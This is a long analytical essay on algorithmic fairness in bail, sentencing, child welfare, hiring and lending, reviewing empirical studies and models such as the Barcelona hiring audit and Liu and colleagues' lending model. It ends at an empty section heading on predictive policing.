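A court that uses a risk score must still decide how much risk justifies detention. The New York bail simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues left this question open, since it compared an algorithm with judges at whatever balance between jail and crime people preferred. Stevenson and Mayson tried to answer it in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*. Under US constitutional law, the government may detain someone before trial if its interest in safety outweighs that person's interest in liberty. Stevenson and Mayson take this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. Because the law forbids punishment before trial, they count harm to the detained person in full.

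They asked people to imagine themselves as both a detainee and a crime victim, and to say, for example, whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled. This avoids putting a price on either experience, which would distort the comparison because a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. The median respondent considered a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article by the same two researchers in The Appeal, adds that nearly a third of respondents had been incarcerated or had a loved one who had. The median answers of people with experience of jail, crime or both were almost identical to the overall results.

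These answers imply a very high threshold. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one such assault on average. A two-week detention could be justified for people with a 50% chance of committing a serious assault in that time, because two detentions, or one month of jail in total, would prevent one assault on average. In a validation study of COMPAS, defendants in the highest risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, causing about 40 times as much harm as it averted.

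Arrests undercount crime, but even if the true rate of violent offending were four times the arrest rate, the court would still cause ten times as much harm as it prevented. The figures are less informative about the most serious crimes, because the survey asked about a nonsexual assault, and a small chance of preventing a murder could outweigh considerable jail time. The survey also omits costs to the state and to everyone else, but Stevenson and Mayson expect such costs on both sides of the comparison and doubt that including them would change the main result.

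A deeper disagreement is about whose harm should count. Many people think that someone credibly accused of threatening another person has a weaker claim to protection than the person threatened. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that this intuition is powerful but find it hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. On their assumptions, a court that used COMPAS to detain everyone in the top risk group would do far more harm than good, even if error rates were the same for every race.

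### Better prediction or wider access

In welfare programmes, the usual aim is to find people who need help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, ask whether an agency should improve its predictions or use the money to screen more people. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom the agency screens, and they compare two small improvements:

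prediction-access ratio = gain from screening more people ÷ gain from better prediction

If the ratio is 2, screening slightly more people does twice as much good as an equally small improvement in prediction. The agency should then expand screening unless that costs more than twice as much as improving prediction.

They measure prediction by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. In their mathematical model, better prediction is most valuable when R² is close to 0, since almost any information beats guessing. It is valuable again near 1, if the agency can screen about as many people as need help. For an R² between 0.15 and 0.85, and an agency that can screen no more people than need help, adding one percentage point to the share screened does at least as much good as adding one to R². (This holds when the people in need make up between 3% and 50% of the population.)

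The researchers then tested the idea on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Their model predicted how long people would stay unemployed, with an R² of 0.15. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. For 10,000 spells with 1,500 that long, the results work out roughly as follows:

| Method | Spells screened | Long spells found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 150 |
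| The model | 1,000 | 420 |
| The model | 2,500 | 840 |
| Perfect prediction | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even a weak model finds almost three times as many long spells as chance would. Perfect prediction would do better than screening 2,500 people with the existing model, but no agency can achieve it. Agencies can only make small improvements, and screening slightly more people usually helps more than predicting slightly better. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It found only 1–8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model did, and caseworkers could understand it. An agency could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people.

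The result assumes that screening someone who doesn't need help causes no harm, which is reasonable for job counselling. It would be wrong to apply the result to fraud investigations or jail, where reaching more people means accusing or detaining more of them. The researchers also count people as soon as the agency identifies them, so the agency still has to find out whether its help works. Expansion can still be expensive when the ratio is above 1, because new caseworkers need salaries every year, while part of the cost of a better model is paid only once.

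### The case for keeping the goal

Narayanan's chapter appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of paired essays, opposite "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. In the book's introduction, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli report that Mitchell considers making algorithms fair morally important but impossible to achieve completely. In her words, no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". She and Narayanan therefore agree that nobody can certify an algorithm as fair without qualification, but they differ over whether fairness in an algorithm is still worth pursuing.

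An aim can be worthwhile even if nobody fully achieves it. Dignum (2021), in *The Myth of Complete AI-Fairness*, argues that nothing is completely fair, and that the goal is to set metrics and thresholds that let people trust a system. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) accepts much of the criticism, including that a perfectly designed system may guarantee little about the full decision process, but says fairness methods are still valuable within broader solutions. It adds that many of the difficulties apply to fairness in general, which is a good reply to Narayanan's point about politics. People would disagree about how far Amazon should make up for segregation even if its managers had drawn the delivery map by hand, so the disagreement is a poor reason to give up on fairness in algorithms specifically.

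The replies work less well against the imagined version of COMPAS without racial disparity. A threshold for error rates doesn't help a court decide whether it should jail people for what they might do. Mitchell's aim and Narayanan's are compatible as long as nobody assumes that achieving Mitchell's also addresses Narayanan's.

### If reform does not come

Courts hold bail hearings every day, and the reforms Green wants could take decades or never happen. Green replies that reformers can pursue whichever changes are achievable where they live, since each does some good on its own. The example of jurisdictions that stopped detaining people for minor offences supports his argument. Narayanan is less hopeful, saying that movements to reform particular institutions have a mixed record and that redistribution remains unpopular with the American public, though he wants advocates to try to change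 public opinion. But a public that resists modest corrections to an algorithm is unlikely to support a larger redistribution.

Green also argues that risk tools make preventive detention look legitimate and so hold back alternatives. If he is right, improving a tool could do lasting damage. Narayanan points out that this is hard to test and is unsure whether narrow fixes make matters worse or merely achieve little. Until there is better evidence, a court that is going to use a tool anyway should correct its known faults, because leaving them in place would certainly harm defendants for the sake of a reform that may not come.

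### If human decisions are worse

Defenders of algorithms often say that the alternative is a biased human. The New York simulation gives them some support, since the algorithm did better than the judges. Narayanan also cites a study by Angelova and colleagues in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to be using information the algorithm lacked. A court that removes its tool but leaves judges with the same powers may well end up with worse predictions and no greater fairness.

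Green rejects the choice between a flawed algorithm and flawed judges. A law that requires release for most minor charges leaves fewer cases for either to decide. This answers the objection only where such a law exists or could realistically pass. Elsewhere, critics have to compare the tool with the judges who would replace it. Narayanan makes a more modest recommendation than abolition. He argues that, for now, predictive tools should support human decision-makers instead of replacing them, and that researchers should study what the best judges do differently.

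### If nobody is responsible

When a whole institution is at fault, everyone in it can blame something else. A vendor can blame arrest records, the police can blame poverty, and a judge can blame the law. Narrow questions make it harder to shift blame. The successes Narayanan lists mostly involved a specific fault and an organisation that could correct it, and Meta's correction had a strong effect only for housing ads, where the government could enforce a numerical standard. Green offers no comparable way to hold a particular official responsible for a particular gap. He wants communities to help decide what to reform, but this does not oblige anyone to act.

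This problem is more serious than the other two because it would remain even if reform were popular and judges were excellent. Dividing responsibility according to Narayanan's three levels could partly remedy it. Legislators could be accountable for the level of risk that justifies detention, the vendor for the tool's errors in each group, and the court for detention rates and appeals. Each would then have something specific to measure and correct, and a defendant with a wrong record would know which office had to fix it.

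## Do fair models lead to fair outcomes?

Narayanan believes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If he is right, a court could hold the vendor of its risk assessment tool to strict error rates and still know little about whom it jails. Researchers can test this because courts and agencies often record both the tool's output and the official's decision. Several studies compare outputs with decisions in American bail hearings, sentencing and child welfare, and a 2026 audit followed job candidates through a whole hiring process in Barcelona.

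### One law, different counties

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects in a 2018 article using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more people and gradually returned to their old habits. Defendants also missed more court dates and committed more crimes while awaiting trial.

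White defendants benefited more from the law than black defendants did, and Stevenson traced this gap to differences between counties. Judges in rural counties, where most defendants are white, became more lenient than judges elsewhere. Once she allowed for regional trends, the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

Invented figures for a state with two counties show how this can happen:

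| | Rural county | Urban county | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Released before the law | 60% | 60% | 60% of each race |
| Released after the law | 80% | 65% | 75% of white, 68% of black defendants |

Within each county, judges release black and white defendants at the same rate, both before and after the law. The state still has a seven-point gap in release rates because most black defendants live where judges responded less to the law. The state would do better to find out why urban judges made so little use of the score than to change it.

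How a tool presents its prediction can also affect decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions, since they may find it easier to defend releasing someone if the tool recommended it. Testing the predictions alone would not reveal this effect.

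### Sentencing in Virginia

Sentencing judges balance more goals than bail judges do. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving them risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines how judges used the scores.

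The researchers first compared people on either side of the tool's cut-off. The tool recommended an alternative to incarceration for people who scored just below it, but not for people just above it, whose records were very similar. Judges were 6 percentage points less likely to incarcerate people just below the cut-off, and gave them sentences about 23% shorter. The tool therefore influenced judges, although they followed fewer than half of its recommendations for an alternative.

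Stevenson and Doleac then measured the tool's overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after courts adopted it. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, so total incarceration stayed about the same. If judges had been jailing the wrong people before, this change should have reduced crime. The researchers found no robust evidence that it did, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

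Part of the explanation is age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable. The working paper estimates how much the tool worsened the position of young defendants relative to older ones, and simulates what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

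| | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect on young defendants | +4 points | +12% |
| Simulated effect of full compliance | +15 points | +53% |

Someone who had tested only the tool would have expected young people to be treated much more harshly than they were. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that what looked like bad prediction in earlier research, including the New York bail simulation, may have been this kind of deliberate leniency.

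Judges were less lenient with black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report in their online appendix that black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than other defendants with the same risk score and similar personal characteristics. The difference was still about 13% after accounting for the sentence recommended by state guidelines, the individual judge and a second risk score. Even if a given score had corresponded to the same risk for every race, judges would still have treated it differently depending on the defendant's race.

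The tool's effect on racial disparities is less certain. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Disparities increased in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges in those courts were also more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants.

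The tool's weak predictions, as well as judges' discretion, help explain why it achieved so little. Given one person who was later convicted of a new felony and one who was not, the tool scored the first person higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers built a more elaborate model with more information, and it was right 59% of the time. Even judges who followed such a tool perfectly might have prevented little crime. In the published version of the article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

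Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only recommend raising the maximum sentence for people with high scores, and judges did sentence people just above the cut-off more harshly. But average sentences fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges from political criticism for lenient sentences. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. The researchers' explanation is a guess about motives, but it fits Albright's finding that advice makes some decisions less risky for judges.

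### Judges who overrule the algorithm

In Virginia, it is hard to say whether a judge who departed from the score made a mistake or had a different aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, whose aim is narrower. They must release most defendants while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and the law forbids them to pursue other goals. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020.

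The city's algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations, and 12% of the recommendations to release. For every 1,000 cases, this works out roughly as follows:

| Algorithm's recommendation | Cases | Released | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 840 | 739 | 101 |
| Detain | 160 | 86 | 74 |
| Total | 1,000 | 825 | 175 |

The algorithm had recommended releasing 101 of the people in jail, more than half of the total. This total includes people who could not pay their bail. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm flagged the right people for detention would not learn why those 101 were in jail.

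The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as in the New York simulation, to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Some judges release nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate that share for all defendants. They did the same for defendants below each risk cut-off to estimate how the algorithm would perform at any release rate. They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for being more lenient.

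About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although this figure could be off by almost 30 points in either direction. Among the people judges released, 15.9% missed court or were rearrested, while the estimate for releasing everyone was 14.7%.

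Judges' hidden goals do not seem to explain these results. If judges were trading accuracy for leniency towards the young, as in Virginia, they should compare much better with the algorithm within a single age group. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge, and at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup.

The more accurate 10% of judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. Their advantage therefore probably came from information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, these more skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on bail, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges were also more likely to detain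 low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, though a gap remained. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were more likely to be in this group.

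A court could not easily use these findings to decide which judges to trust. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably. Experience, party and legal training did not predict skill, although former police officers were less likely to be among the more skilled judges. The setting is also unusual, because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. Judges who had time to question defendants might use their discretion better, or they might react to more irrelevant details.

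The same judges can use a tool differently from month to month. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. A defendant's chance of going to jail therefore depended partly on how close the election was, which no test of the algorithm would include.

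### Child welfare workers who narrowed a gap

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child abuse hotline decide which reports the county should investigate. An algorithm scores the risk to each child. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the staff. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

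Workers told the researchers they considered a family's whole situation and made allowances for things the algorithm handled badly. An earlier study of the same hotline by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova makes this account more believable. A technical fault had made the tool show some incorrect scores, and workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

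The 20% figure is hypothetical, since the county never let the algorithm decide alone. An investigation can protect a child from harm or frighten an innocent family, so a smaller gap is not necessarily a better result. To show that workers had made decisions fairer, researchers would need to know which uninvestigated children were in danger. Still, the hotline is good evidence that staff can reduce a disparity in a model's output. Like the best bail judges, hotline staff seem to have improved on a score when they knew something relevant that it left out.

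### A hiring service with equal totals

The studies of courts and child welfare each look at one official's response to one score. Hiring usually takes several steps, and candidates can drop out at each one. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches jobseekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a platform owned by an outside company. The records cover September 2017 to September 2022 and contain about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

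The process has seven stages, and the agency lacks important information about every one:

| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description and requirements | A procedure for checking the requirements for bias |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | A record of the terms |
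| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks profiles | The platform's matching rules, and a record of which filters analysts use |
| 5. Results | The platform returns matching profiles | A record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses candidates | Reasons for choosing or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Handover | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on what happened next |

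The filters at the fourth stage include sex and age, so an analyst could exclude all women or everyone over 50 from a search without leaving any trace.

The overall result looks fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. Based on these shares, women were about 0.93 times as likely as men to be hired, well above the 0.80 benchmark.

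Galdón-Clavell then compared how often analysts shortlisted women and men for different kinds of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

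Women did as well as men when competing for part-time and low-paid jobs, but worse for full-time and better-paid ones. An average can hide this difference. If half of each sex's entries were for full-time jobs, the overall shortlisting rates would be 10.6% for women and 11.8% for men. That ratio of 0.89 would pass the benchmark, even though the ratio for full-time jobs is far below it.

Women's share of candidates also fell between matching and shortlisting in some industries. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share fell by smaller but significant amounts in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the other fifteen. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men. It was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors, so the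 gap did not arise only because women and men work in different industries.

Analysts shortlisted a smaller share of women than men in all four age groups, and the gap was larger in some groups than in others. Among people aged 46–55, they shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. From the youngest group to the oldest, the ratios of women's shortlisting rate to men's are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77. The gap does not widen steadily with age, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as widening.

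### People who never appear in the data

The audit found nobody aged 55 or over at any stage, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Older people may not have registered, analysts and employers may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset before the auditors received it. The audit cannot show which of these happened, and in the last case the agency would not have excluded anyone.

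A disparate impact ratio cannot reveal this problem, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate to compare. Galdón-Clavell noticed the group's absence by comparing the candidates with a labour force survey. An auditor who only compares the groups in a dataset can miss a group that was excluded entirely.

Results for very small groups are almost as difficult to interpret. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates in 3.51% of entries, compared with 11.89% for men. There were only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, so 10 were shortlisted, when men's rate would have produced about 34. A statistical test suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain this large difference. The agency also forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers, but this is much weaker evidence of a disparity. It forwarded even Spanish candidates in only 0.518% of entries, a rate that would produce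 one or two from a group of 285.

Candidates from outside Spain also did worse. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates, 5.80% of those from elsewhere in the EU and 6.48% of those from outside the EU. Galdón-Clavell treats this as a warning sign rather than a firm result, because 14.5% of records lack a country of origin and none include language skills or whether Spain recognises a candidate's qualifications.

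### A gap that shrank over five years

The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. An auditor would have reported a serious problem from the 2017 data alone, but a small one from the 2022 data alone. There is no record of anyone deliberately trying to reduce the gap or retraining the model.

Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. Gaps in percentage points tend to shrink when rates fall. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have dropped from 6.5 to about 3.3 points with no change in women's chances relative to men's. It actually dropped to 1.3 points. Assuming similar numbers of men and women, the disparate impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Women's relative chances therefore probably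 improved, but by less than the fall in the gap suggests.

Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor fairness continuously. The Barcelona figures support checking more than once. They also show that monitoring only one number can mislead, because a gap can shrink through fairer treatment, stricter shortlisting or both.

### How much the Barcelona audit proves

The audit cannot show that a fair model led to unfair outcomes, because nobody knows whether the model was fair. Neither the agency nor the auditors had access to TalentClue's matching, so nobody tested it. Galdón-Clavell presents the audit as evidence of what people miss when they test only a model, but the reassuring figures, 51.5% and 49.8%, compare people at the start and end of the entire process, including the analysts' choices and the employers' decisions.

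Galdón-Clavell's findings show that one overall comparison can hide large differences. The findings are all statistical, including the absence of older people, and came from calculating the same ratio for smaller groups and earlier stages and from using an outside survey. They are evidence against relying on broad averages, and a defender of statistical measures could cite them as an example of what careful measurement achieves.

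The overall comparison is also the least reliable part of the audit. It depends on data about whom employers hired, which the agency did not collect systematically, so the apparent equality at the end may reflect which employers reported back.

The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, which is their most serious gap. Some of the disparity could reflect the jobs' requirements if the men shortlisted for full-time engineering jobs had more relevant experience than the women, but if the women had more, the disparity would be worse than it looks. Ferrara's test for rankings, which compares people with the same qualifications, could not be run on these records. Candidates' preferences could also explain some of the full-time gap, since analysts may take into account the hours a candidate wants to work. Galdón-Clavell's argument that preferences cannot explain the gap, because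 analysts choose whom to match with each vacancy, is therefore too strong.

Education is one possible explanation that has little to do with gender directly. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications 40–42% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women made up 58–62% of candidates in several of the more educated categories, but 37% of those with a secondary certificate. A preference against overqualified people would therefore reduce women's chances even if no analyst or algorithm considered sex. Such a preference might still be unfair, but the agency would need a different fix than it would for a biased search filter.

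The audit also could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates, so it does little to help the agency decide whether to question the vendor, train its analysts or recruit more widely.

Some of these results are less certain than they look. The same person can appear in many entries, and one analyst may reject dozens of people for the same vacancy. Standard significance tests treat every entry as independent, so they probably overstate the evidence. Gender is missing from 24% of records. The ratio of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs is also just below the benchmark, and would have met it if analysts had shortlisted 13 more women for every 10,000 entries.

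Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which conducts audits of this kind, and recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators. Eticas could benefit if agencies followed that advice. This is a reason for another team to repeat the analysis, but it does not make the figures wrong. The audit also discloses that some data are missing and that it cannot establish causes.

### When a test of the model predicts the outcome

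In a decision with two options, such as release or detention, a simple formula connects the model's output to what happens to people. Let f be the share of a group that the model flags, u the share of those flags that officials override, and v the share of unflagged people whom they detain anyway. The group's detention rate is

D = f(1 − u) + (1 − f)v

If officials never override the model, u and v are zero and D equals f, so testing the flags also tests the decisions. Automated systems can come close to this. Meta's software delivers each ad without an official approving the audience, which is one reason that correcting the software changed who saw housing ads.

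Where officials have discretion, equal flag rates lead to equal detention rates if the override rates also match, or if the differences cancel out. In the earlier hypothetical example, officials overrode only flags. The mid-Atlantic city's figures suggest that overriding release recommendations can matter more, because the algorithm recommends release for most people. Suppose it flags 16% of two groups and judges override 54% of the flags in both, but they detain 10% of unflagged people in one group and 15% in the other. Detention rates are then 15.8% and 20.0%, a gap of more than four points. If the groups instead differed by five points in how often judges override flags, the gap would be less than one point.

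The same reasoning applies to errors, since judges may correct more mistaken flags in one group than in the other. Calibration within groups is an even weaker guide to the outcome, because judges can know exactly what a score means and still treat people with the same score differently, as they did in Virginia.

A test that finds bias in a model is usually more informative about outcomes than one that finds none. Officials who partly follow a biased tool will pass on part of its bias, unless their overrides happen to remove it. The Allegheny hotline workers were unusually good at correcting their tool, but they still left a gap almost half as large as the one it would have produced. Finding no bias in the model is much less informative because officials can create a gap that the model does not have.

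Narayanan is therefore right to call the relationship nebulous when an institution does not record what its staff do with a model's output. A court with good records can calculate u and v for each group and see how far its tool's results carry over into decisions. Barcelona Activa could not do this, because it did not know how the platform ranked people or which filters its own analysts had used.

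## Does a fairness result hold after deployment?

A court that calculates its flag and override rates for one year cannot assume they will be the same the next. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank over five years with no record of anyone trying to shrink it. A gap can also open without anyone trying to cause it. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a research survey, concludes that one-off approaches to fairness fail to capture unfairness over long periods.

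### Three reasons a result can expire

A fairness result can stop holding because the population changes. Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 80% of applicants who have moved several times recently and 10% of everyone else. If one in five people in each of two groups has moved that often, the model flags 24% of both groups. Then rents rise where most of group A lives, and the share of its members who have moved that often grows to two in five. The same model now flags 38% of group A and still 24% of group B.

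People can also change how they use a system. Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits after the state's bail law took effect, and other bail judges were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain when an election was near. Such changes alter the override rates, u and v, in the formula for a group's detention rate, while a change in the population alters f, the share of the group that the model flags.

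Finally, decisions can change the people or data a system later handles. If a lender approves a loan and the borrower defaults, the borrower's credit record gets worse, and the next lender sees a riskier applicant. If police patrol one street and skip another, they record crime only on the first, and the next forecast uses those records. In these cases the deployer helps cause the change, and can do so while meeting its chosen fairness measure every day.

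### How equal lending can hurt borrowers

People usually assume that a fairness measure helps the group it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this assumption with a mathematical model of a bank that lends to two groups. For each group, the model uses three quantities:

- the score distribution, π(x), which is the share of the group with credit score x;
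- the selection policy, τ(x), which is the chance that the bank lends to a member of the group with that score;
- the expected change in score, Δ(x), for a borrower who starts at x.

Borrowers with score x repay with probability ρ(x). Repaying changes their score by c₊, which is positive, and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative, so

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The average change for the whole group, Δμ, is the sum of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x) over all scores.

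Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. Borrowers with a 90% chance of repaying then gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 points on average. Those with a 70% chance gain 5 points, and those with a 50% chance lose 25. The bank earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, so on average it makes money only on borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

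Group A, the disadvantaged group, has 100 members. Ten have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. Group B has 900 members, each with either a 90% or a 50% chance. A bank free to maximise its profit lends to ten people in group A, who gain a total of 350 points, an average of 3.5 points across all members of the group.

Because group B is so large, the bank can best meet statistical parity by keeping all its good customers there and lending to more people in group A, from the highest scores down, until the two lending rates match. The effect on group A then depends on how many good customers group B has:

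| Lending policy | Loans to group A | Average change in group A's score |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 10 | +3.5 |
| Parity, with 30% of group B likely to repay | 30 | +4.5 |
| Parity, with 34% likely to repay | 34 | +3.5 |
| Parity, with 48% likely to repay | 48 | 0 |
| Parity, with 60% likely to repay | 60 | −3.0 |

At 30%, parity gives loans to 20 more people who benefit on average. At 34%, it also gives loans to four people who lose on average, which cancels the improvement. At 48%, the group's average score does not change. At 60%, the group gets six times as many loans as it would from an unconstrained bank and ends up with worse credit.

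Liu and colleagues proved that statistical parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In some settings, statistical parity causes a decline when equal opportunity does not. Their experiments on FICO credit scores from 2003 agreed with the predictions.

In this example, the unconstrained bank never makes group A worse off, because it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and borrowers benefit on average when that chance is above 67%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result under what they call a mild assumption. A lender that made much of its money from late fees might profit from loans that hurt its borrowers, in which case seeking profit would not protect them.

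Three other assumptions matter:

- People with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.
- Being refused a loan does not change anyone's score on average.
- The analysis covers one round of lending.

Assuming that a refusal has no effect on the applicant may make wide lending look worse than it is, since someone who cannot borrow to repair a car may lose a job. Liu and colleagues show how to include this harm by subtracting the effect of a refusal from the effect of a loan.

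The bank may also underestimate how likely people are to repay. If the 70 members of group A with the lowest scores actually had a 70% chance of repaying, the 60 loans in the last row would raise the group's average score by 6 points instead of lowering it by 3. Liu and colleagues found that when a bank underestimates a disadvantaged group in this way, fairness measures do harm in a narrower range of cases. Whether parity helps therefore depends partly on whether the scores are fair to the group.

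A regulator who knew Δ(x) could skip the fairness measure and aim for the outcome directly. In the example, the bank would lend to the 30 people in group A who benefit on average and nobody else. It would expect to lose $1,000 on the 20 extra loans, but the group's score would rise as much as possible. In practice, the regulator would first need an accurate estimate of Δ(x), which is hard to get.

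### More than one round

A policy that helps a group in the first round may not help it in the second. Suppose that borrowers in group A move up one of the three levels when they repay and down one when they default, unless they are already at the top or bottom. With parity at 30%, the number of people at the top rises from 10 to 23 after one round, because 14 of the 20 people in the middle repay. Almost nobody is left in the middle, so if the bank keeps lending to 30% of the group, six of the next loans go to people at the bottom, and the number at the top falls to about 21.

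D'Amour and colleagues used simulations to study such effects in 2020. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), they found that analysing a single step fails to predict long-term behaviour, even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

*Simulating Eutopia* presents a lending simulator in which the population reacts to the lender. The lender learns by trial and error, and its objective can include one of several definitions of fairness. Objectives based on equal opportunity left a fifth to a quarter of each group without any loans, and the disadvantaged group's access to credit declined throughout the simulation. Only one objective kept results equitable between groups, within groups and over time. It measured what happened to people rather than which decisions they received. The researchers offer the simulator as a test bed, not as a guide for real lenders.

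A policy can produce unfair outcomes for a long time before it produces fair ones. In simulations that started from FICO data, *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) found policies under which two groups' chances of getting and repaying a loan eventually became similar, but the gaps were large for the first 20 steps. If each step were a year, many people in the disadvantaged group would face those gaps for much of their working lives.

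Groups may not stay equal either. In the deliberately simple model of *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), two groups with equal advantages reach parity on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly separates them for a while. If network effects give one group even a very small advantage, the separation can become permanent. The researchers conclude that reaching statistical parity once is not enough, because unfairness will always reappear. They showed this only for their model, but it is a good reason not to assume that parity will last.

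All of these results depend on how well the simulation matches the world. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates lending, opioid risk scoring and predictive policing, takes its assumptions from existing studies and describes its method as a kind of "what-if" analysis. That description fits the whole literature. The simulations show that a fairness measure can fail over time, and they help people see why, but they do not measure how often real lenders have harmed borrowers this way.

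### Patrols that produce their own evidence

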